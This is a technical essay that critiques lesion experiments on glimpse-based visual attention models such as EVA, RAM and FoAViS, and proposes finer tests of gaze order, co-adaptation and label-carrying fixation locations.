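On CIFAR-10, shuffling the order of glimpses lowered accuracy by 0.3 points in RAM and DRAM, 1.4 in MRAM and 8.5 in EVA. Pan and colleagues conclude that EVA's scanpaths "encode a meaningful sequential strategy for recognition", and that the policies of RAM and DRAM depend less on fixation order.

They note that EVA's later fixations depend on earlier ones, and infer that the order in which it gathers evidence matters. But a model may need its early glimpses to decide where to look next without needing them in that order to classify the picture. Stock and Anderson's model may be an example. On images of a handwritten 6, its last glimpse tends to move right, to the closed loop that distinguishes the digit from a 1. The model might need the earlier glimpses to find the loop, but once it has all the crops, their order could be irrelevant.

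A shuffle tests only how the network combines glimpses, because the experimenter records the locations before changing their order. RAM's gaze policy could therefore still choose each location carefully, even though shuffling lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points. EVA's 8.5-point loss shows that its classifier depends on some aspect of the original order, but the test doesn't identify which.

The random-gaze scores make it harder to accept that EVAFOLLOWS a meaningful strategy. EVA scored 71.3% on its own points in shuffled order and 70.5% on random points. If its policy finds especially informative places, one would expect them to remain useful in any order, as they do for the other models. The table gives each model's advantage over random gaze in percentage points, first with its own scanpath intact and then with the same points shuffled.

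| Model | Own points, own order | Own points, shuffled | Share of the advantage that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAM | 18.1 | 17.8 | 98% |
| DRAM | 23.8 | 23.5 | 99% |
| MRAM | 9.6 | 8.2 | 85% |
| EVA | 9.3 | 0.8 | 9% |

After shuffling, EVA's remaining advantage over random gaze is 0.8 points, only slightly larger than its standard error of about 0.6, so it may be zero. The locations RAM and DRAM choose are useful in any order, while EVA's are little better than random ones unless the model visits them in the right order.

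EVA may still choose informative places despite this result. Random points are spread over the whole image, while EVA's points may lie closer together and cover less of it. Its glimpses could be more informative individually but more repetitive, and the two effects could cancel out. Comparing the coverage of EVA's scanpaths with that of random ones would help settle this.

### Why shuffling might hurt EVA

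DRAM has the same convolutional encoder as EVA, and MRAM has the same division of labour between its layers. DRAM lost almost no accuracy under shuffled gaze and MRAM lost only a little more, so neither feature is enough to cause a large drop. EVA differs from both in its variable spread, its gate and a training loss that covers every step. It is also a single trained network, so some of the difference may come from that particular training run.

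EVA may have learned a useful schedule, such as surveying the picture first and then settling on the object. The examples Pan and colleagues give fit this idea. In one, EVA first predicts "automobile", changes to "ship" when it has only a narrow view, and returns to "automobile" after later glimpses show more of the body. Shuffling the glimpses could put the narrow view last and leave the model with the wrong answer. The order would then be useful, although the same schedule might suit nearly every picture with little adjustment.

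Early glimpses could matter more than late ones in other cases. In one failure, EVA switched from "dog" to "cat" early and never switched back, despite further glimpses. If early predictions tend to persist, shuffling could cause errors by moving a misleading glimpse to the start. These individual examples show that both patterns occur, but not how common either is.

A less flattering explanation is that shuffling may disrupt EVA's gate, which responds to changes in the model's predictions. If EVA normally makes small movements, consecutive glimpses have similar content and its predictions probably change gradually. A shuffled path might go from a wheel to the sky and back to the wheel, so the predictions could swing back and forth. This would increase their spread, open the gate to new evidence and make the network keep less of what it had already gathered.

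On this account, EVA would lose accuracy because shuffling disrupted the gate, even if the original order contained no sensible strategy. Random gaze could disrupt the gate in the same way, which would help explain why the shuffled and random scores are so close. This is a hypothesis, since Pan and colleagues did not report the gate's values under any lesion.

A version of EVA trained without the gate scored 78.96%, only 0.8 points below the full model. Shuffling that version's scanpaths would be an easy first check. If its accuracy also fell by about 8 points, the gate could hardly be the main cause of the drop. A loss of 1 or 2 points would support the hypothesis, though training without the gate may also have changed how the network moves its gaze.

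### A warning from video classifiers

Research on video shows how much a crude test can exaggerate the importance of time. In *What Makes a Video a Video*, Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) tested how much C3D, a network trained to classify human actions from 16-frame clips, relies on motion. In the simplest test, they repeated one frame from each clip 16 times. Accuracy fell from 79% to 54% on UCF101, a dataset with 101 kinds of action, and from 47% to 31% on Kinetics, which has 400.

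Repeating a frame removes motion, but it also does two other things. It gives the network a completely still clip, which is unlike the clips it trained on, and it may discard the one frame that reveals the action. Huang and colleagues corrected for each effect without changing the classifier:

1. They trained a second network to turn one frame into a plausible 16-frame clip. Its training compared C3D's internal responses to the generated clip and the real one, and used no action labels. On UCF101, this reduced the loss from 25 points to 9.
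2. They tried different frames from each clip and kept the one that gave the most confident prediction. Together, the two corrections reduced the loss to 6 points on UCF101 and 5 on Kinetics.

The real motion in the clips therefore contributed at most 6 points on UCF101, less than a quarter of what the crude test suggested. The generated clips also contained movement, but the second network inferred it from a still picture. For example, it could add movement typical of juggling without any information about what this juggler did.

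Their lesion is closer to centre-fixed gaze than to a shuffle, because it repeats one input and discards the rest. A shuffle keeps every glimpse, so it can't lose the decisive one. It can still produce sequences that were rare in training, with longer jumps or sudden changes of content. If such sequences lower EVA's accuracy at all, the useful information in the order of its glimpses contributes less than 8.5 points. We can't estimate how much less from the video results, because C3D and EVA are very different networks.

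Huang and colleagues also found that the need for motion varied widely between classes. C3D did about as well without the real motion on around 40% of the UCF101 classes, including walking with a dog, which can be recognised from the dog. Push-ups were among the classes that needed motion most. *Only Time Can Tell* (2019) identified the action classes that people or models need temporal information to recognise, and reported that video models ranked differently when compared on only those classes.

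EVA's average could hide similar differences. A loss of 8.5 points could mean that every CIFAR-10 class lost about that much, or that eight classes lost 4 points each while cats and dogs lost 26.5 each. In the second case, order would matter mainly for telling similar animals apart, and the average would overstate the loss for classes such as trucks.

### Finer tests of order

A full shuffle changes everything about the order at once. More limited changes would show which part of it EVA needs.

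| Change | What stays the same | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the path | Every jump length | Whether early and late glimpses have different roles |
| Swap neighbouring glimpses | The rough timing of every glimpse | Whether exact transitions matter |
| Keep the first glimpse in place | The starting view | Whether EVA depends on how it begins |
| Keep the last glimpse in place | The final view | Whether the latest evidence dominates |
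| Freeze the gate | The gate's normal values | Whether disturbance of the gate causes the loss |

Reversing the path is especially useful for distinguishing two of the explanations. If EVA's memory gives more weight to late glimpses and its gaze tends to reach the best evidence late, reversal should hurt more than an average shuffle. In the three-step toy memory, reversal lowers the weight of the informative glimpse from 1 to 0.25, while a shuffle lowers it to 0.58 on average. If the harm from shuffling comes from long jumps, reversal should do little harm because it keeps the jumps the same length.

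Swapping the first glimpse with the second, the third with the fourth and so on moves each glimpse by one step and, in the toy memory, would change its weight by at most a factor of two. If EVA still lost nearly the full 8.5 points, it would have to depend on particular transitions between glimpses. If it lost only half a point, the glimpses would only need to come at roughly the right time.

The first glimpse needs separate treatment because the gaze policy normally doesn't choose it, and a full shuffle moves it to a later step in eleven cases out of twelve. The experimenter can keep it in place and shuffle the other eleven glimpses, then run a second test that keeps only the last glimpse in place. If accuracy recovered from 71.3% to 78% in the second test, most of the apparent strategy would consist of finishing on a good view.

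#### Separating a strategy from a smooth path

Another experiment would be to draw twelve random points, as under random gaze, and visit them along a short path so that each jump is small. If EVA's accuracy rose from 70.5% to 77%, its classifier would benefit from smooth movement even when the locations were unrelated to the image. If accuracy rose by only half a percentage point, smoothness would be an unlikely cause of the loss.

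Scanpaths borrowed from other images can test whether order matters, as well as how well gaze fits the picture. The test would impose each borrowed scanpath twice, once in its original order and once shuffled. If EVA scored, for example, 77% with the original order and 70% with the shuffled one, order would matter even for a path generated for a different picture, which would suggest a general scanning pattern. If both scores were about 70%, the value of EVA's order would depend on the particular image.

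#### Many orders for each image

Twelve distinct glimpses have about 479 million possible orders, so a test with one shuffle per image gives little information about any single image. An overall score of 71% could mean that EVA gets the same 71% of images right whatever the order, or that every image has a 71% chance of a right answer, depending on the shuffle.

Repeating the test with, say, 99 orders per image would distinguish these cases. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) does something similar on a smaller scale. It uses the average similarity score from five random shuffles as a baseline when comparing the order of model and human fixations.

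For each image, the experimenter could also rank the model's own order among the 99 random ones by the probability the model assigns to the correct class. If order made no difference, the original would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places. If EVA's order ranked in the top ten for half the images, it would be unusually good for those images. For RAM, this test could show whether order has no effect or whether gains on some images cancel out losses on others in the total.

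#### Freezing the gate

To test the gate hypothesis directly, the experimenter records the gate's values $\bar\beta_1, \dots, \bar\beta_T$ during an ordinary run, then shuffles the glimpses and forces the gate to take the recorded values. Each value $\bar\beta_t$ can stay with step $t$, so that the gate opens and closes on its usual schedule, or move with its glimpse, so that step $t$ uses $\bar\beta_{\pi(t)}$ and each crop gets the same gate value as before.

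If accuracy rose from 71.3% to 78% in both versions, disturbance of the gate would account for most of the loss. If accuracy stayed near 71% in both, EVA would depend on the original order for some other reason. If it recovered only when the gate values moved with their glimpses, that would suggest the gate normally picks out particular crops as important. As with the replay control, forcing the recorded values in the original order should reproduce the original answers.

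### Order in human recognition

Psychologists have run a similar test on people. Scanpath theory (Noton and Stark, 1971) predicts that repeating a sequence of eye fixations helps a person recognise a picture. Earlier evidence was correlational, but Foulsham and Kingstone (2013), in *Fixation-dependent memory for natural scenes*, ran five experiments that controlled where people could look. Participants studied pictures and later had to recognise them.

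People recognised pictures better from the regions they had fixated before than from random regions. The general spatial distribution of the fixations did not explain this advantage. However, people did no better with their own fixations than with someone else's, and keeping the fixations in their original order did not help either.

People resembled RAM and DRAM more than EVA, since the places they glimpsed mattered but the order didn't. The comparison is loose because remembering a particular scene differs from naming the class of a new one. Still, it gives no reason to treat EVA's sensitivity to order as human-like.

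However, where people look next depends on where they have already looked. *DeepGaze3.5-VL* predicts each human fixation from the ones before it, and shuffling the fixations made its predictions for the later ones much worse. Even so, Foulsham and Kingstone found no benefit from preserving the order when people had to recognise the scene.

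## When the classifier has adapted to its own gaze

All four lesions share a weakness because they test the classifier on glimpse sequences that the gaze policy it trained with would rarely or never produce. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from *distribution shift*, a difference between training and test inputs. For example, a network that has never trained on random glimpses may misclassify a truck from twelve of them, even if they contain plenty of evidence.

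This is likely because the policy and the classifier learn together and adjust to each other (*co-adaptation*). A lesion therefore removes the chosen locations and also breaks the match between the locations and the classifier.

### Crossing the training gaze with the test gaze

An experimenter can separate the two effects by training a second network of the same design on random gaze, then testing both networks under both kinds of gaze. Hassler and colleagues did this on ImageNet with FoAViS. One version learned its gaze policy and classifier together, while the other trained on fixations drawn uniformly at random. Both took four glimpses, the first always at the image centre. To test the random-trained network on learned gaze, they made it follow the scanpaths the other network had produced on the test images. Each figure is an average over three seeds.

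| | Tested on random gaze | Tested on learned gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on random gaze | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| Trained with a learned policy | 63.3% | 68.5% |

Let $A_{RL}$ be the accuracy of the network trained on random gaze and tested on learned gaze, and name the other cells in the same way, with the training gaze first. The full advantage of learned gaze over random gaze is then

$$A_{LL} - A_{RR} = (A_{RL} - A_{RR}) + (A_{LL} - A_{RL}) = 2.6 + 2.2 = 4.8$$

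The first bracket is the gain from giving better locations to a classifier that never adapted to them. The second is the further gain from training with the policy.

A lesion test uses only the bottom row of the table, and would report a loss of 5.2 points. The other two cells show what that loss consists of:

$$A_{LL} - A_{LR} = (A_{RL} - A_{RR}) + (A_{LL} - A_{RL}) + (A_{RR} - A_{LR}) = 2.6 + 2.2 + 0.4$$

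Only half of the loss matches what an unadapted classifier gains from the same locations. Another 2.2 points are lost because the benefit of training with the policy disappears when the gaze changes. The last 0.4 points are lost because random gaze harms a network more when it has not trained on it. The standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.3 points in any cell, so the two larger parts are well established. The 0.4 is less certain, with only three networks of each kind.

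The split also depends on which change comes first. If we start from the top left cell and change the training before the test gaze, the new training lowers accuracy by 0.4 points and the better locations then raise it by 5.2. Both calculations are correct, because the learned locations add twice as much accuracy for the network that trained with them. A figure for how much accuracy a set of locations adds therefore means little unless the classifier is specified.

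The four-model comparison on CIFAR-10 has only the bottom row, so EVA's 9.3-point loss under random gaze could have very different causes. Suppose a second EVA, trained on random gaze, scored 77% on random gaze and 78% on the first EVA's scanpaths. The better locations would account for 1 point of the loss, training with the policy for 1.8 and unfamiliar input for 6.5. If the second EVA instead scored 71% on random gaze and still scored 78% on the scanpaths, the locations would account for 7 points and unfamiliar input for only 0.5.

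### Is the adapted network better in general?

Hassler and colleagues offer two explanations for the 2.2 points, and both could be true. A network that trains on informative glimpses may learn better image features, or its memory may learn to combine such glimpses more effectively. In FoAViS, the policy's learning signal does not change the encoder or the memory, so they can adapt to the policy only through the glimpses they receive in training.

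If the learned policy had simply produced better features, the adapted network should have an advantage under any gaze. Hassler and colleagues imposed several other scans on both networks:

- The triangle scan visits three points around the centre, each about a third of the image width away from it.
- The quadrant scan visits the centre of each quarter of the image, which takes five glimpses in total.
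- The saliency scan goes to the place where the classifier's last convolutional layer responds most strongly, and avoids anything within a quarter of the image width of an earlier fixation.

They also used policies from versions of FoAViS trained to segment images from two other datasets, ADE20K and COCO-Stuff. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

| Test gaze | Trained on random gaze | Trained with a learned policy | Difference |
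|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.7 | 63.3 | −0.4 |
| Triangle | 65.0 | 65.3 | +0.3 |
| Quadrant (five glimpses) | 65.9 | 66.1 | +0.2 |
| Saliency | 65.6 | 66.7 | +1.1 |
| Policy from ADE20K | 64.7 | 65.5 | +0.8 |
| Policy from COCO-Stuff | 64.9 | 65.5 | +0.6 |
| Policy from ImageNet | 66.3 | 68.5 | +2.2 |

The adapted network has almost no advantage under scans that ignore the image. Its advantage is larger when the gaze follows the image's content, and largest with the policy it trained with. Most of the 2.2 points therefore seem specific to certain kinds of glimpses. The saliency row is weaker evidence than the others because each network computed its own saliency map, so the two received different locations.

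At least half of the random-trained network's gain from better locations does not require a learned policy. The triangle scan, which uses no information about the picture, raises the network's accuracy by 1.3 points over random gaze, compared with 2.6 points for the learned locations. Spacing also matters for the saliency scan. Without the rule against returning to earlier fixations, it scores 63.7%, the same as random gaze.

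The result of the lesion test also depends on which gaze replaces the model's own. The adapted network loses 5.2 points with random gaze, 3.2 with the triangle scan and only 1.8 with the saliency scan. A report that a model "loses 5 points without its gaze" is therefore incomplete unless it names the replacement.

To test how narrowly the classifier has adapted, an experimenter could impose one seed's scanpaths on another seed's classifier. ImageNet policies trained from different seeds often select different locations. Even after the same earlier fixations, their next fixations were at least 20% of the image width apart on average. If accuracy stayed near 68.5%, the classifier would have adapted to informative glimpses in general. If it fell to about 66%, the classifier would depend on the particular policy it trained with.

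### Labelling every pixel

The results are different for segmentation, in which the network has to assign a class to every pixel. The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the area where the prediction and the correct label overlap by the area that either of them covers, and then averages over the classes. Hassler and colleagues report these scores, in per cent, after four glimpses:

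| Training gaze and test gaze | ADE20K | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| Random, random | 21.8 | 23.2 |
| Random, learned | 22.8 | 24.1 |
| Learned, random | 21.7 | 23.4 |
| Learned, learned | 24.3 | 24.9 |

On ADE20K, better locations account for 1.0 point of the 2.5-point advantage, and training with the policy accounts for the other 1.5. On COCO-Stuff, they account for 0.9 and 0.8 points. Neither adapted network did clearly worse than the random-trained one under random gaze. One likely reason is that all the segmentation networks started from an ImageNet network trained on random gaze.

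For the random-trained networks, the learned locations were no better than simple scans. The triangle scan scored 22.6 on ADE20K and 24.2 on COCO-Stuff, about the same as the learned policies. The quadrant scan scored higher than both, at 23.1 and 24.8, although it used one more glimpse. It may be hard to improve on evenly spread glimpses when the whole scene needs labels.

The adapted ADE20K network still scored 1.4 points higher with its own gaze than with the triangle scan, but the random-trained network gained only 0.2 points when the policy's gaze replaced the scan. Most of the policy's apparent value came from the network's adaptation to it. A lesion test that used the triangle scan on the adapted network alone would therefore overstate how much better the policy is than a fixed pattern at finding places to look.

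This problem grows with the number of glimpses. Hassler and colleagues ran the networks for up to 20 glimpses without retraining them, and random gaze gradually caught up with learned gaze. For the random-trained segmentation networks, the advantage of the learned locations fell to about zero or below at the largest numbers of glimpses. The adapted networks did better with their own gaze throughout. A lesion test at 20 glimpses would therefore still show a loss, even though the learned locations no longer gave an unadapted network any advantage over random ones.

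Each FoAViS glimpse includes some information from the whole image, so its figures can't be used to correct EVA's. But EVA takes twelve glimpses of a very small image, and random crops cover most of it, so one would expect adaptation to account for a large share of the loss.

### Scoring every policy with one classifier

An older remedy avoids training a second version of each model. In *Probabilistic Hard Attention Model For Sequentially Observed Scenes*, Rangrej and Clark (2021) gave the glimpses chosen by several policies to a single ordinary classifier, so differences between the models' own classifiers could not affect the comparison.

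Their own model predicts the features of regions it has not yet received. It estimates how much a glimpse at each possible next location would change its class probabilities, then looks where it expects the largest change. They compared it with random gaze and with two versions of RAM. One was trained to classify the image only after the last glimpse, as in the original, and the other, RAM+, was trained to classify it after every glimpse. All the models took seven glimpses, which together covered less than 44% of the image.

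When each model used its own classifier, RAM and RAM+ did better than random gaze on photographs of house numbers. On four sets of natural images, including CIFAR-10, even RAM+ did worse than a model trained and tested on random glimpses. This could have meant that RAM+ chose poor locations or that its classifier was weaker, since RAM+ uses one memory both to recognise the object and to steer the gaze, while the random model needs its memory only for recognition.

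To decide between these explanations, Rangrej and Clark trained a convolutional network on complete images. They then masked everything in each test image except the glimpses a policy had chosen, and had this network classify the result. RAM+ beat RAM on all five datasets. Both beat random gaze on house numbers but still fell behind it on the natural images, so a weak classifier was not the whole problem. Their own model's glimpses gave the highest accuracy on every dataset. They suggest that RAM's policies struggle when a picture contains several objects or a repeated pattern, such as a spider's web, where random gaze can do reasonably well.

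The CIFAR-10 result is hard to reconcile with the lesion test on RAM, in which random gaze lowered accuracy by 18.1 points. Rangrej and Clark's version of RAM had fewer glimpses than the other and no periphery. But if both results held for the same network, the lesion loss would mainly show that RAM's classifier had adapted to the glimpse locations it usually received, and could not show that RAM had found better places to look.

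One policy can also choose better locations than another but give lower accuracy with its own classifier. Hassler and colleagues tried a version of FoAViS in which the policy's learning signal also reached the encoder and memory, with an extra term to stop the policy from settling too firmly on a single location. This version tended to do slightly worse than the standard one when each used its own classifier, but its scanpaths did slightly better than the standard version's when given to a random-trained network.

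The common classifier also faces a distribution shift. Rangrej and Clark's network was trained on whole images, but more than half of each test image was masked. A few adjoining glimpses might form a patch fairly similar to the training images, while scattered glimpses leave many artificial edges. Some policies could therefore score higher or lower for reasons unrelated to the information in their glimpses. The method also ignores the order of the glimpses, so it can't be used to explain a drop in accuracy under shuffled gaze.

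### A classifier trained for any gaze

A shared classifier trained on many different glimpse sequences would reduce this problem. *CanViT* (Berreby, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that could serve this purpose. CanViT is a transformer with a large spatial memory, the canvas, in which each cell corresponds to a fixed part of the image. It learned to reproduce the features that DINOv3, an existing vision network, computes from the whole image, training on about a billion glimpses with random positions, zoom levels and sequence lengths. Since this training involved no gaze policy, CanViT could not adapt to one.

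Berreby and colleagues then froze the network and compared several ways of choosing glimpses for segmentation on ADE20K. CanViT reached 38.5% mIoU after a single blurred view of the whole scene. The table shows its scores after further, closer glimpses.

| Policy | One further glimpse | Four further glimpses |
|---|---|---|
| The four quarters in random order | 41.3 | 44.7 |
| The quarter with the least certain labels first | 42.2 | 44.7 |
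| Learned with Q-learning | 42.7 | 45.0 |

Q-learning trains a network to predict the reward for each possible choice, here the reduction in CanViT's segmentation error. The learned policy's advantage over random order fell from 1.3 points to 0.3 because the fixed scheme covers the entire scene by the fourth glimpse. CanViT did not change, so none of this advantage comes from the classifier adapting to the policy. But the policy could still adapt to CanViT, and its locations might be less useful to a different network.

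Berreby and colleagues also tested the effect of viewing order. One policy goes from coarse to fine, starting with the whole scene, then its four quarters, then sixteen smaller tiles. Another takes the same 21 views in reverse. The coarse-to-fine order reached a higher peak accuracy on both segmentation and ImageNet classification. A network can therefore be sensitive to order without having adapted to a learned policy. Familiarity may still contribute to the difference, because half of CanViT's training sequences began with a view of the whole scene, and few would have ended with one.

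A third test, relevant to centre-fixed gaze, gave CanViT the same view of the whole scene repeatedly. Its accuracy first rose and then declined. Extra processing can therefore help even without new input, but the decline supports the suspicion that repetition itself can reduce accuracy. In RAM or EVA, this may happen sooner, later or not at all.

CanViT allows a fair comparison of policies, but it doesn't show how well a classifier could do if it trained with one of them. FoAViS gained 2.2 points on ImageNet from such training. Berreby and colleagues describe training CanViT jointly with a policy as a natural next step.

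### What retraining costs

Training one FoAViS network for ImageNet takes about three days on four high-end graphics processors, and the two-by-two design needs several networks of each kind. The larger problem is that a retrained network is a different model, so its results no longer describe the original one.

Researchers who study explanations of image classifiers face the same trade-off. A simple way to check a heat map is to delete the pixels it marks as important and measure the loss of accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that the loss may only reflect how much the altered images differ from those the network was trained on. Their method, *remove and retrain*, deletes the marked pixels from both the training and the test images and trains a new network on what is left. If those pixels held information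 available nowhere else, the new network should do badly too. By this test, many popular methods identified important pixels no better than random selection.

A retrained network may learn to use different features from the original. If an experimenter removed the wheels from every picture of a truck, the new network might do just as well using the side panel, even if the original had depended completely on the wheels.

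The same applies to gaze. Retraining measures what information a gaze policy makes available, so if EVA were retrained on random glimpses and reached 79%, we would know that random glimpses contain nearly all the information the task requires. A lesion measures what one trained network does when its gaze changes, and the original EVA would still lose 9.3 points under random gaze.

Retraining can also introduce a new cue. If the coordinates of the imposed scanpaths carry information about the class, a retrained network could learn to use them, and the glimpses would seem more informative than they are.

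In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) instead kept the model under examination and looked for a better way to leave out part of its input. Blacking out pixels can bias a convolutional network's predictions, an effect they call *missingness bias*, and this can distort explanations based on such tests. Vision transformers offer a more natural alternative, because they divide an image into patches and can process it with some of them left out.

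Glimpse models already work with most of the image missing, so the unfamiliar part of a lesion is usually the sequence of glimpses rather than the gaps. Including some random, shuffled and fixed scanpaths in the original training would make the lesioned input familiar, and the experimenter could then test the model without changing it afterwards. This isn't possible for a model that has already been trained, and it may reduce the benefit the classifier gets from adapting to its own gaze.

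A short period of further training is a possible compromise for an existing model. The experimenter could copy EVA, freeze its image encoder and train the memory and classifier on shuffled scanpaths for a few passes through the training images. A control copy would receive the same extra training with the scanpaths in their original order. If accuracy under shuffling rose quickly from 71.3% to 79% while the control stayed near 79.8%, most of the original loss would have come from unfamiliar sequences. If accuracy under shuffling stayed near 71%, the memory could not easily adapt to the new order, although longer training might change that.

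## What a lesion result says about a model's reasoning

Pan and colleagues conclude from the four lesions that EVA's scanpaths are "functionally meaningful rather than merely decorative visualizations". This claim could mean any of four things, and the lesions support some much better than others.

| Claim | Lesion that bears on it | EVA's result | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanpath affects the answer | Any of the four | Losses of 8.5 to 60.2 points | Which images it affects |
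| The content of the glimpses is what affects the answer | Random gaze | 70.5% accuracy at locations unrelated to the image | Whether coordinates also help under the model's own gaze |
| The order reflects a strategy | Shuffled gaze | A loss of 8.5 points | Why the order matters |
| A person can read the reason for a decision from the scanpath | None | No result | The whole claim |

The scanpath clearly affects the answer in all four models, as expected, because their classifiers receive pixels only through glimpses. RAM and DRAM lose about twice as many points as EVA under random gaze, so by this standard their scanpaths are at least as functional. Pan and colleagues' contrast between EVA and these two models depends only on the shuffled condition.

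A very simple policy could also produce EVA's losses. Suppose a model follows the same spiral from the centre outwards on every image, and its classifier has trained only with that spiral. Centre-fixed gaze would remove the outer part of the view, corner-fixed gaze would remove most of the object, and random gaze would produce unfamiliar sequences. Shuffling would also hurt performance if the model's memory was sensitive to order. The spiral would help the classifier, but it would be the same for a cat and a truck, so it would not explain why the model told them apart.

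### When the location carries the label

A gaze that depends on the image can mislead in another way. Suppose a model that distinguishes cats from dogs starts at the centre, then looks left if the first glimpse suggests a cat and right if it suggests a dog. The classifier receives the coordinates of every glimpse, so it can learn that "left" means "cat" and ignore the later pixels. A person who sees that the later fixations landed on a tail might wrongly conclude that the model used the tail to identify the cat.

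The lesions could easily support this mistake. Random gaze would scramble the code and push accuracy towards chance, just as if the model could no longer see some informative places. Shuffling would do almost no harm, because it changes the order of the fixations but not their locations. RAM and DRAM show a milder version of the same pattern.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that this happens in a related type of system, in which two networks train together. A selector receives the whole input and picks a few features to reveal, and a predictor has to give the label from those features alone. The selected features are supposed to explain the prediction. When one such system, L2X, could reveal only a single pixel of each handwritten digit, it still reached 96.0% accuracy. A single pixel's value carries very little information about the digit,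 but the selector had recognised the digit and passed the answer on through the position of the pixel it chose.

They also proved that training can favour such codes. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises each extra feature, then the best solution reveals at most one feature per input. A fixation on CIFAR-10 can also carry enough information for a code. Identifying one of ten classes takes about 3.3 bits, and a classifier that could only tell which cell of a 4 by 4 grid the fixation fell in would still get up to 4 bits.

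To detect a code, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on random subsets of features. Because these subsets were chosen independently of the image, EVAL-X could not learn what a selector's choices stood for. The table gives the accuracy of each system's own predictor and of EVAL-X on the pixels that system selected from handwritten digits.

| System | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
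|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The first three systems train the selector and predictor together. REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues designed to avoid the problem, trains its predictor on random subsets instead. They point out that training a new predictor on the selected features would not expose a code, because the new predictor could learn the code too.

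Glimpse models need a code less than L2X does. The gaze policies of RAM, MRAM and EVA cannot access the whole image, so they can signal "cat" only after a glimpse has suggested it, and the memory can pass that evidence to the classifier anyway. DRAM is more exposed because, in its original design, the coarse view of the whole image can influence the answer only through the choice of location. A location code would carry class information from that view to the classifier.

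In EVA, the lower layer sets the gaze, and the gaze coordinates can reach the classifier only through that layer. Pan and colleagues plotted the states of both layers in two dimensions, averaged by class. The classes separated clearly in the upper layer but only weakly in the lower one. This is slight evidence against the coordinates strongly encoding the class, since the lower layer would need to represent the class to encode it in them. However, a two-dimensional plot leaves out much of what a layer contains.

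Random gaze provides better evidence because it makes the coordinates unrelated to the image, so they can't carry the label. EVA still gets 70.5% right, and that performance must come from pixels. The same is true of RAM's 43.5% and DRAM's 38.4%, so none of these models relies only on a label encoded in the coordinates. When EVA chooses where to look, it could still use the coordinates as a second source of information, even for images it can classify from pixels.

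FoAViS allows a comparison similar to the one with EVAL-X. In Hassler and colleagues' tests, its learned scanpaths gave accuracy 2.2 points lower with a network trained only on random gaze than with the network trained alongside the policy. A location code could plausibly explain some or all of that gap, but the gap is much smaller than L2X's, which was 84.6 points.

### Keeping the locations and changing the content

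A more direct control replays the model's own scanpath with different pixels. If $l_t^{(i)}$ is the model's fixation on image $i$ at step $t$, the network receives

$$\tilde g_t = f_g\big(z_t,\ l_t^{(i)}\big)$$

where $z_t$ is a replacement crop. The simplest choice is a uniform grey. If accuracy stayed at 30% on CIFAR-10, the coordinates would have to carry information about the label. A score of 10% would be less conclusive, because grey crops are unfamiliar input and the classifier may use the coordinates only when the pixels look normal.

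The experimenter can avoid that problem by taking natural crops at the recorded coordinates from an image of another class, then counting how often the model's answer matches the class of the image that supplied the scanpath. Suppose the model gives 2,500 wrong answers in 10,000 runs, and the scanpaths come equally often from each of the nine other classes. If the locations had no influence, about one in nine wrong answers, or 278, would match the scanpath's class. If 900 matched, the locations would be biasing the model towards the class of the image they came from.

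A scanpath made for another image could affect the model's answer through the pixels it selects as well as through its coordinates. A scanpath made for a cat, for example, might land on a dog's ears and miss its muzzle, which could make the dog look more like a cat. The grey version rules this out, so the two controls work best together.

### Multimodal models that zoom in

Researchers have recently run similar tests on multimodal models, which process both text and images. Some of these models can crop and enlarge parts of a picture while reasoning about it. Unlike RAM or EVA, they also receive the whole picture, so a crop mainly adds detail.

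In *VisualNeedle* (2026), the model searches for information in crowded scenes. It still decides when and where to zoom, but the experimenters change what the tool returns. GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, had the following accuracies:

| What the tool returned | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The requested crop | 31.22% |
| A random region of the image | 23.67% |
| The requested crop as a mosaic | 12.67% |
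| The requested crop, blurred | 11.33% |
| A black image | 8.33% |

Requested crops scored 22.9 points higher than black images, so the content of the crops matters. Random regions recovered 15.3 of those points, so the choice of location matters less. Some random regions may contain the target by chance, and *VisualNeedle* tests this with a version that excludes it. A sharp view of a random region also helped more than a blurred view of the requested one, so the crop's position alone can't provide much of the answer.

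*Visual Scaffolding* (2026) comes closer to the swap proposed for glimpse models. Its model inserts features from selected cells of the image into its reasoning. The experimenters replaced these with features from other cells of the same image, keeping the length, markers and positions of each block. Replacing every block completely lowered accuracy from 55.48% to 2.38% on a counting task and from 59.44% to 2.78% on a path task.

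Replacing half of the features lowered accuracy on the path task by 50.28 points. The outputs were about as long as before, and the share that were invalid rose by only 1.11 points, so broken formatting can't explain the loss. The model uses the inserted content. But wrong content can mislead the model, so replacing the content may lower accuracy more than leaving it out would.

Zooming might also help just because the model gets a second chance to answer. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) tests this by letting the model propose a region and then returning the original image. The second attempt alone raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average, and by at most 3.5 points for any model.

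Accuracy varied more with the location of the crop. It was 38.6% when the crop's intersection over union with the target was below 25%, about the same as the 39.0% without a crop, and rose to 48.6% when the overlap was at least 75%. This is only a correlation, and pictures where the target is easy to find may also have easier questions.

Other models seem to make little use of their crops. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) reports that existing models largely ignored the visual information in their reasoning, and that this information was often insufficient to support the answer and sometimes irrelevant to it. Crops can therefore be essential to the answer in some models and have little effect on it in others, even if the displayed reasoning looks equally convincing.

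### What a lesion says about function

A lesion can show that a part matters without showing what it does. Jonas and Kording (2017) illustrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* with a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early Atari games console, disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start each of three games.

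Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game, so a researcher might conclude that the chip had a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that one game needs and another does not.

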